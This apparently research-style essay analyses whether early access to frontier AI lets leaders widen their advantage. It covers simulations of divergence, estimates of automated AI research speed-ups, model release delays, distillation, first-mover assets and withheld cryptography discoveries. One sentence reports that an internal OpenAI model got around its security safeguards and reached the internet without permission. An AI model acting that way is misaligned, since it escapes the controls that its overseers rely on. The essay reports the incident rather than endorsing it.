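A longer head start made an extreme gap more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. This is largely because the model's equations are linear, apart from the switch between scarce and plentiful hardware, so the head start sets the initial size of a lead and the feedback parameters determine whether it grows. Slow investment delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

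Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving technology, meaning a positive λx. The investment loop accounted for 80 of the others, and the loop between use and technology alone accounted for only two, mainly because growing use soon ran into hardware limits. Sytsma's essay of the same name gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with self-improvement and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improvement took only three years.

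Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. In the strongest version, a package of measures such as controls on advanced chips cut both β and μ by 30%, lowered λx by 0.06 and tightened the hardware limits. It averted a 100-fold gap in 92.8% of the cases without self-improvement (a figure based on only about eighty runs), but in only 11.5% of the cases with it. The package was less effective with self-improvement because lowering λx from 0.30 to 0.24 slows the leader but doesn't stop its technology gap from reinforcing itself. Acting sooner helped in the cases with self-improvement, but even an early, strong response averted the 100-fold gap in only about a quarter of them.

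### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulated percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities that a 100-fold gap will happen. The most important range is the one for λx, which Sytsma drew evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. As a result, λx was positive in 62.5% of runs, and in those runs the technology gap reinforced itself from the outset. A positive λx always makes the gap grow in this model, because the right-hand side of the first condition becomes negative and the left-hand side can't be negative.

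About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and about 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only about 5% did, and more than half converged. Someone who thought self-improvement had a 20% chance would therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 20% of the time. That rises to about 42% at even odds, which is roughly the chance that MacAskill and Moorhouse gave to AI research feeding back into ever faster progress. These figures still assume that all of Sytsma's other ranges are right.

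The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on several guesses. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software progress is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and assumed that automating AI research would make this four times faster. Sytsma also assumed that half of the extra progress would count towards the general quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader after leaks and imitation. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1. The simulations can't settle whether leads will erode, because people who expect erosion dispute how much a leader can keep to itself.

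"Diverging" is also a weaker result than it sounds. It describes the 16% to 38% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, in which the gap was growing after 20 years but had not reached 100-fold. The leader's income in these runs was on average only 1.3 times the follower's, an advantage that few people would call decisive.

A 100-fold gap can mean a lag of years or months, depending on how fast incomes grow. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so the follower is about 6.6 years behind if incomes double every year and about 6.6 months behind if they double every month. Sytsma's equations track the gaps but not how fast either economy grows, so they can't distinguish these cases. Two identical economies on the same accelerating path, six months apart, could appear in the model as a technology gap with a positive λx, although the follower would always be six months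 behind.

The model also has no random breakthroughs that could let the follower overtake. A mid-range technology advantage lasting three months would put the leader only about 13% ahead before any feedback, but in an unstable run that lead grows every year. In practice, a single discovery could reverse a 13% lead. The Pólya urn and its variants are more realistic in this respect, since a colour that starts ahead can still end up behind.

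Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work people can do. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, but that feedback through deployment is weaker while human labour remains important.

The two blocs also do not trade goods, and the follower has no allies. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world addresses both omissions. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If growth accelerated everywhere at once, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it, so a leader would first need more than half of world output. The essay argues that an American lead in AI might plausibly achieve this, partly on the grounds that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

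Forethought finds another objection more convincing, that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. American AI companies would compete to sell their models abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are there. A German manufacturer might use an American model to design better robots, which others could then study in Germany. The essay concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In Sytsma's terms, that effort would have to raise λx towards zero or above, while the leader's own companies would have strong incentives to lower it.

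### From blocs to an access list

Sytsma's blocs develop AI, use it and build the hardware that runs it. A customer with early access usually only uses AI, so most of the feedback that could widen its lead depends on whoever develops the AI and builds the hardware.

A bank with a ten-month head start can't improve the model, so it has no equivalent of a positive λx. Its technology gap disappears as soon as its competitors get the model, instead of fading over several years. The developer may improve the next version by learning from how the bank uses the model, but the other customers will get that version too. The bank's higher profits don't automatically give it a bigger lead in AI either. They might if chips were scarce and the developer sold capacity to the highest bidder, because the bank could then buy more access to the next model than its competitors.

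The bank might keep an advantage in deployment because it has already reorganised its work and trained its staff. Under Sytsma's values for λz, which draw on how quickly people adopted smartphones, a deployment gap would halve every two to eight years. Smartphone adoption is a loose guide to how banks adopt AI, but the range suggests that part of a head start of a few months could last for years, even if the gap never grew.

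A government that only has early use of a company's model is in a similar position to the bank. If it can also build data centres, fund research and restrict what its companies sell abroad, it is much closer to one of Sytsma's blocs.

The comparison between loops and decay applies to any access arrangement. To judge whether an early holder's lead will grow, one can ask what the holder gains from being ahead, whether those gains help it get further ahead, and how quickly others catch up. In the model, these matter more than the length of the head start. Shortening early access from twelve months to three would make the initial lead smaller, but the lead would still grow if the loop were strong enough. If the loop were weak, even a two-year head start would fade.

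Developers are the early holders most likely to have a strong feedback loop. They use their models before anyone else, learn from their customers, spend their income on chips, and can use an unreleased model to help build its successor. The simulations depend most on the strength of this last effect, which Sytsma had to assume.

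## Whether developers can widen their lead with their own models

Sytsma had to assume how much a developer's unreleased model helps it build the next one. Amodei argued in an essay that AI systems would eventually help make smarter ones, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

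A developer uses its best model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data. The research goes faster and produces a better model, which then does more of the research on its successor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that this loop could run fastest through software. A developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take years to manufacture.

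Chan and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and on one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that a model as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

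### When the loop accelerates

A large automated staff speeds up research, but the research won't necessarily keep accelerating, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. For example, they can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and the next gain of the same size takes more work.

Economists summarise this balance with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and r is 1.4. Doubling the total effort then multiplies efficiency by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, so the same chips can run 2.6 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work, but with 2.6 times as many researchers it takes about three-quarters as long. If r is 0.7, the chips can run 1.6 times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes about a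 quarter longer. The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case that r is above 1 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They found that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden guess that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress.

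Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Using the average, they calculate that if software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

These estimates are rough. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range includes values well below 1. The data also come from years when developers were adding chips quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may be due to the chips. In that case, r would be lower for a developer with a fixed number of chips. r must also fall below 1 at some point, because software can't become infinitely efficient.

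*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the newest estimate, separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Efficiency lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and capability lets AI do research tasks that only people could do before. Both are necessary. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be at most ten times faster. If AI could do every task but ran no more efficiently, the same chips would have to cover more tasks, with less computing power for each.

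Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency. Each works like r, and the loop accelerates only if both are above 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happens in 49% of simulations that allow for this uncertainty. It never happens when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, and happens 85% of the time when it is in the fastest fifth. Published measurements of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so better data could raise or lower the 49% substantially.

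A developer can gain from its own model even if r is below 1. A model that makes research twice as fast gives its owner an advantage over others for as long as they lack it. If r were above 1, that advantage would grow from one model to the next.

### Whether chips limit the loop

Researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests in AI require computing power. If chips are scarce, a developer's millions of automated researchers might have to wait to run experiments.

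Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how each company changed its mix of staff and computing power as the relative cost of the two changed. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can replace one input with the other fairly easily, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back its research.

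One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power in two ways and got opposite results. When it measured computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which implies that researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips. When it instead measured how many experiments close to the size of a frontier model a company could run, the elasticity was about zero, which implies that more researchers would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

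The 27 observations in the data can't settle which version is right, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power on research as on training, a ratio that comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The disagreement is about whether small experiments are informative. If researchers can learn what will work in a huge model by testing it in a tiny one, chips are a mild constraint. If the test has to be nearly as big as the model, more efficient software doesn't help much, because developers use the savings to train bigger models and the tests grow with them.

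Long training runs are another limit. Chan and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more, and a developer can't fully use a new model until the run ends. Meanwhile, it can improve an existing model by training it further on particular skills. Eth and Davidson expect such workarounds to allow an intelligence explosion, but accept that both limits would slow it.

If chips are the main constraint, developers gain less from exclusive use of a model and more from exclusive use of a data centre. The ranking of the leading companies would then depend more on how much they can spend than on who finished a model first.

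### How much AI already speeds up the laboratories

Developers have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of its research and development that AI did by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. It also covers how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

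OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's agents did three days of work for each day its human researchers did. By November, agents were finishing 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

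Such figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. OpenAI itself warned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't increase as much as the figures did. If agents run ten times as many experiments and most of the extra ones are uninformative, the next model doesn't arrive ten times sooner.

The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Scores on an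 index that combines many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI and was twice the old rate with it, AI was making research about 1.7 times as fast. That would be a large effect for a technology that did little of this work two years earlier, but it is far below the tenfold speed-ups of a rapid takeoff.

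When METR included models from all developers, the index was rising only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR said this may differ from the result for Anthropic alone because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors.

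Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, but its public wording was more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", but wrote in the private version of the same report that it was plausible the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

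OpenAI's progress seems to have sped up too. In late 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of how well the company's models predict text after the first and largest stage of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe the graph as showing a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so.

The gap between unreleased and released models is harder to measure because outsiders can't test unreleased models, but it can be roughly inferred from the rate of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, a somewhat shorter doubling time than the 129 days Metavert gives. At that rate, if a developer's newest model is six months from release, its employees can already give it tasks four times as long as customers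 can give the public model. If release is a month away, the tasks are only about a quarter longer.

### A follower that buys the leader's model

Parker Whitfill has raised another objection to the idea that the loop protects a lead. Suppose a leading developer uses model A to build model B, uses B to build model C, and then sells access to C. A follower can buy that access and use C to build model D without having paid to develop A, B or C.

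Whether a developer can widen its lead with its own model depends on how soon it sells access to that model. Suppose the leader's new model makes research four times as fast, and the best model the follower can use makes it twice as fast. The follower switches to the leader's model on the day of its release, and the two companies are otherwise equal. Over six months, the leader makes 24 months of progress, measured in months of research without AI. If the leader takes six months to release the model, the follower makes 12 months of progress. If the leader takes one month, the follower works at double speed for one month and at four times normal speed for five, and makes 22 months of progress.

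| Release after | Leader's progress in six months | Follower's progress | Gap in progress | Time to cover the gap at fourfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 months | 22 months | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 3 months | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months |

Every month of delay adds two months of progress to the gap, because the leader is working at four times the normal speed and the follower at twice. A speed-up changes the order of the companies only if some of them can't buy it, so a modest speed-up that one company keeps to itself matters more than a fourfold one that everyone can buy. With speed-ups closer to METR's estimates, such as 2x for the leader and 1.5x for the follower, a six-month delay would produce a gap of three months of progress, and a one-month delay a gap of two weeks.

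The last column of the table suggests that a lead measured in time has a limit. Suppose the leader finishes a new model every six months, each doubling research speed again, and releases it six months later, so the follower is always one model behind. After six months the gap is 12 months of progress, which the follower could cover in three months with the model it has just received. After a year the gap is 36 months of progress, which would take 4.5 months to cover, and after eighteen months it is 84, which would take 5.25.

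The gap in progress grows sevenfold in a year, but the gap in time approaches six months and never exceeds it. If the leader always released after one month, the limit would be one month. The loop makes a given delay more valuable, as faster progress always does, but it doesn't make the delay longer. To get more than six months ahead, the leader would have to hold back later models for longer than earlier ones, or hold back something the follower can't buy.

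The example favors the follower by assuming that it has as many chips as the leader and can buy as much access to the model as it wants. If the follower could afford only enough access to make its research three times as fast, it would make 17 months of progress in six months, seven fewer than the leader, even if the model were released after one month. The gap would keep growing after release by one month of progress every month.

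### What lengthens the delay and what shortens it

A leading developer can most reliably lengthen the delay by keeping its best model to itself. In the interviews described earlier, half of the researchers who gave a clear view expected developers to do this with models capable of AI research. A developer can also sell weaker models, or strong ones that do only narrow tasks, and use the full version internally. Or it could sell the full model to everyone but limit how much each customer can use, which would restrict customers' AI research because that research takes a lot of computing power.

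Each of these choices costs money. A developer that sells only last year's models loses customers to competitors with newer ones, and it needs the income from customers to buy chips. A company can therefore most easily afford to keep a model to itself if it has no close competitor, or if its investors care more about research than sales. The delay is partly a result of the lead, because a company far ahead can wait without losing customers. The delay also helps it stay ahead.

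A developer could instead sell its model but forbid customers to use it to build a rival. This term would be hard to enforce. Much of AI research is ordinary programming, so a request to make a training program faster looks much like a request to speed up any other program. A follower could also buy access through another company. The term would work best against a large competitor that the leader could sue, and worst against one in a country whose courts wouldn't take the case. The developer could train the model to refuse to help with AI development, but it would then also refuse universities and the many firms that train small models for their own use.

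Distillation partly solves the follower's problem, because it works even if the leader's model would refuse to help with research. In the worked example, if the follower could close half of the remaining gap this way on the day of release, a six-month delay would leave it six months of progress behind instead of twelve.

Developers defend against distillation by making their models' outputs less useful to copy. OpenAI, for instance, has hidden its models' full reasoning from customers so that competitors can't train on it. Using a model only internally prevents distillation completely, since a follower can't copy the answers of a model it can't query. Distillation therefore shortens the time a follower needs to catch up after release, but not the wait before release.

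Leaked methods can help a follower during that wait because it can use them without access to the model. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing that evidence also makes it harder for outsiders to check how fast the loop is running. Stealing the weights would help a follower even more, because it would then have the whole model, with no quota or terms of use.

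Rivals at the same level shorten the delay more than any of these. If two developers each have a model that makes research four times as fast, neither gains on the other by keeping its model private. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI now does a large part of their research. Their figures measure different things and can't be used to tell which company is faster, but nothing in them suggests the two-to-one difference in the example. The delay is longer for a smaller company or a university, which has no comparable model and depends on what the leaders sell.

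Once an open-weight model matches a capability, terms, quotas and prices can no longer keep that capability from such a follower. In the latest measurement, by Raschka, the newest leading open model trailed by only 64 days. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that the lag is four months, and they hope that the spread of technology might preserve some checks on power.

In the worked example, a follower that the leader refused to serve would wait for the internal period plus this lag. If the leader released its model after one month and an open equivalent arrived two months later, the delay would be three months and the gap six months of progress. The follower would still need chips to run the open model, and matching the leader's score on a public test doesn't prove that the open model is equally good at research. The lag is about twice as long on tests with private questions, which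 developers can't prepare for.

The lag could also grow. Companies that release open weights depend partly on distillation and published methods, so a leader's measures against rivals slow them too. The lag is now a few months because developers release models quickly, and it might be longer if they released them more slowly.

### Why the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead

The price of training a model of a given quality keeps falling, which should help followers. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training also improves the models each developer can train with the same budget, so the developers who spend the most on compute may keep their lead.

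Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount can train a better model than before. The largest investors also benefit from the performance effect, so by the time others can afford models as good as the leaders' earlier ones, the leaders have better models.

Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year, and one company spends $1 billion on training while another spends $100 million. The smaller company can afford to match the larger one's current model after about 3.3 years, when the cost has fallen tenfold. By then the larger company has made another 3.3 years of progress. Cheaper training makes the old capability widely available but doesn't shorten the gap. The gap comes from the difference in budgets, so the leader can keep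 it without secrecy.

Pilz and colleagues describe conditions under which the gap closes anyway. If a task has a ceiling, further spending eventually adds nothing and everyone reaches the same level. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example. The leader can still keep its customers if it has built its model into products that they find hard to leave. Small advantages matter more in direct contests, where a slightly faster trading firm can take most of the profit and a slightly better lawyer can win the case.

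AI research seems far from any ceiling. A better model helps build a still better one, so the performance effect probably dominates there for a long time. That gives the leaders a reason to keep spending, and is one reason to doubt that falling prices alone would let followers catch up.

Their model leaves out two things that have opposite effects on the leaders' advantage. It assumes that everyone gets efficiency improvements at the same time, but if leading developers keep their best methods secret, the access effect slows down for everyone else. It also assumes that companies can use only the models they train themselves, which rules out Whitfill's follower. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget can rent the leader's model and benefit from the billion-dollar training run for the price of using it.

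Renting the model doesn't give a follower a billion dollars' worth of chips to train its own. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right and a lack of large experiments holds research back, a better research assistant adds little at a company that can't run them. A follower with plenty of chips, such as a large technology company that has fallen behind, is in a much better position to benefit from renting the model than a start-up is.

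### Waiting before using a new model

Developers can also choose to delay using their own models. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on models that build their successors. The delay applies only to Anthropic.

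In the worked example, the leader would use its old model for the first half-month, at double speed, and the new one after that. With a six-month delay before release, it would make 23 months of progress instead of 24, so its lead over the follower would be eleven months of progress instead of twelve, a hardly noticeable difference. With a one-month delay, its lead would be one month instead of two.

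The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the rule far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the original proposal to slowing down, instead of stopping, while driving towards a cliff in fog. The forecasters Gould and Bostock (2026) modelled the rule in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

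Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave similar estimates for the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

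Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model used for the estimate slightly understated the effect. Anthropic's researchers kept working on improvements that would go into the postponed training run. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission.

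A delay by the leading company does little to change who is ahead if its rivals learn from its work. Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being the leading company "also accelerates the field". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues for slowing American companies on similar grounds, since Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If this is right, a leader that slows down loses less of its lead than the length of the delay.

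A waiting rule that covers only the developer can still give a follower the advantage. Suppose a law required the leader in the worked example to wait 60 days before using its new model for research, but let it sell the model after 30. The leader would make 20 months of progress in six months and the follower 22. Amodei's proposed law would avoid this in principle, because it forbids anyone to use the new model to improve future frontier models during the wait. To enforce that, a regulator would have to know what customers were doing with the model, and developers face the same difficulty when they forbid customers to build rivals.

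## Which gains from early access last

If competitors will soon be able to buy the same model, an early holder can stay ahead only by using its head start to gain something it keeps afterwards. The argument's third premise is that early holders can do this on a large scale.

Suppose a bank gets a frontier model ten months before its competitors. It uses the model to process loan applications in an hour instead of a week, and reorganises its lending department around it. While testing its systems, the bank finds a flaw in payment software that every bank uses, and the supplier repairs it. The bank also designs and patents a more secure chip for its cards.

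The bank's advantage in speed disappears once its competitors have the model and can also process loans in an hour. Its reorganised department stays better than theirs until they copy it. The repair protects every bank equally. Of these gains, only the patent stops competitors from doing what the bank does.

| Kind of gain | Examples | Who has it once everyone has the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Patents, land, power and chip contracts, orbital positions | Only the first holder, until the right expires or someone takes it away |
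| Copyable | Know-how, redesigned work, records from use | The first holder, then whoever learns or copies it |
| Shared | A repaired software flaw, a published proof | Everyone |
| Temporary | Faster work on the same task | Everyone, so it no longer puts anyone ahead |

A temporary gain can have lasting effects. A bank that is faster than its rivals for a while keeps the profits it makes in that time, and perhaps some of the customers. Those with early access can also share a gain they could have kept. Anthropic (2026), for example, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude had written in 11 days.

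### Buying things that are scarce

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, described three ways a company can gain by being early. It may lead in technology, through patents or because its costs fall with experience. It may acquire scarce assets, such as mineral deposits or good locations, before others bid for them. Or it may win customers who then find switching inconvenient.

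Most of the moves MacAskill and Moorhouse list in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from buying mineral deposits to building solar farms in space, are ways to acquire scarce assets early.

Suppose a developer expects electricity to become much more expensive, and signs a fifteen-year contract for 100 megawatts at $60 per megawatt-hour. If the market price then doubles, the contract saves the developer about $53 million a year compared with a rival that buys at the new price. The saving would be the same even if the developer's models had fallen behind by then.

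Early access helps a developer buy underpriced sites only if the developer knows something that the seller doesn't. By now, most utilities and landowners know that AI companies want electricity, and they can charge accordingly. Early access to a model might improve a developer's forecasts, but the developer's main advantage in bidding for sites is money, which a rich company has without any head start.

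The asset also has to be scarce, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves give reasons to doubt that raw materials and energy are. They write that people have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon, and that it is hard to find a valuable mineral whose reserves ever ran out. Sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times the energy people use today. A leader would have trouble cornering any of these. Grid connections, building permits and space in chip factories are more promising targets, because their supply takes years to expand.

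The law already limits most of the moves on the list, though unevenly.

| Move | What the law already limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buying up minerals or power sites | Competition authorities can challenge exclusive deals that shut out rivals. Governments can review foreign purchases, refuse permits and buy land compulsorily | Many ordinary purchases, each too small to attract attention |
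| Solar farms on the high seas | The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars states from claiming the high seas, and gives coastal states control over installations within 200 nautical miles | Building further out without claiming the water |
| Solar farms or mines in space | The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating any part of space | Occupying good orbits. A US law of 2015 also lets American companies own what they extract |
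| Mass patenting | An invention has to be new and not obvious, US and British courts accept only people as inventors, and a patent normally expires after 20 years | Large numbers of valid patents, each with a human inventor |
| Shaping regulation | Laws on bribery and lobbying | Most ordinary lobbying |

Legal limits are clearest for claims to the sea and space, and weakest for purchases. The treaties also depend on other states to enforce them, which might be difficult against a country that was far ahead.

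Legal rights such as patents last for a fixed number of years however fast technology moves, so a rapid takeoff would change their value. Most patents would be worth less than they are now, since competitors would soon invent something better. But a patent on something that every later design needed would be worth far more. Land with a grid connection would hold its value, because it doesn't become outdated.

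Some rights come with a duty to use them. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates satellite frequencies, requires operators to start using frequencies within seven years of reserving them. This deadline discourages hoarding in ordinary times, but a takeoff could be over before the deadline arrives.

### A secret about encryption

An early holder can also keep knowledge to itself. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

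Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the findings only weaken them or break them completely (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had also reported progress, but less. The government asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

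A few other organisations know more than the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirming that his company had received a briefing and could not yet give all the details. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common methods of encryption.

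The companies have shared the warning but not the method. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The new standards use different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses. Anyone can follow this advice without knowing what the companies found.

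The method for breaking encryption could still give its holders a lasting advantage, because new encryption can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. An intelligence agency that could break the old encryption a year before anyone else would keep whatever it had read, even after the secret got out. Nobody has produced evidence that an agency has used these weaknesses this way.

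Knowledge of a cryptographic weakness will probably not stay secret for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third could too. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. The knowledge also loses value as organisations replace the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

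Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November, the company also published work on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Goldwasser estimates that the attack from that work would need astronomically large quantum computers to threaten today's systems.

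The company therefore published results that attackers couldn't yet use and withheld those they might use. This is sensible because publishing the withheld results would help criminals as well as researchers, but it means the knowledge most useful for gaining power over others is the least likely to spread. Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Customers will then find it harder to repeat the discovery with the models they can buy, and may have to wait months for an open-weight model that is good enough.

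### What longer experience with AI is worth

Most early customers will gain know-how rather than secrets or property. In 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. A company that gets a model early can start this slow reorganisation sooner.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The paper followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But people became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees began building tools to keep track of the agents. Other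 companies can copy those tools without making the mistakes that led to them.

Several studies have tried to measure how much experience with AI helps users. For the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic used a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kinds of task, and 4 when it also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use.

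Anthropic suggests that the gains from early adoption may be self-reinforcing, but acknowledges that experienced users could also succeed more often because people who get poor results stop using the product. Suppose half of all new users have work that suits the model and succeed 70% of the time, while the other half succeed 60%. New users then average 65%. If everyone in the less successful half quits within six months, the remaining users average 70%, 5 points more than newcomers, although nobody has learned anything. Comparing people on similar tasks removes only part of this effect.

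Even if the whole gap came from learning, it would be small. The bank's competitors could catch up after about six months of experience if most of the learning happens early.

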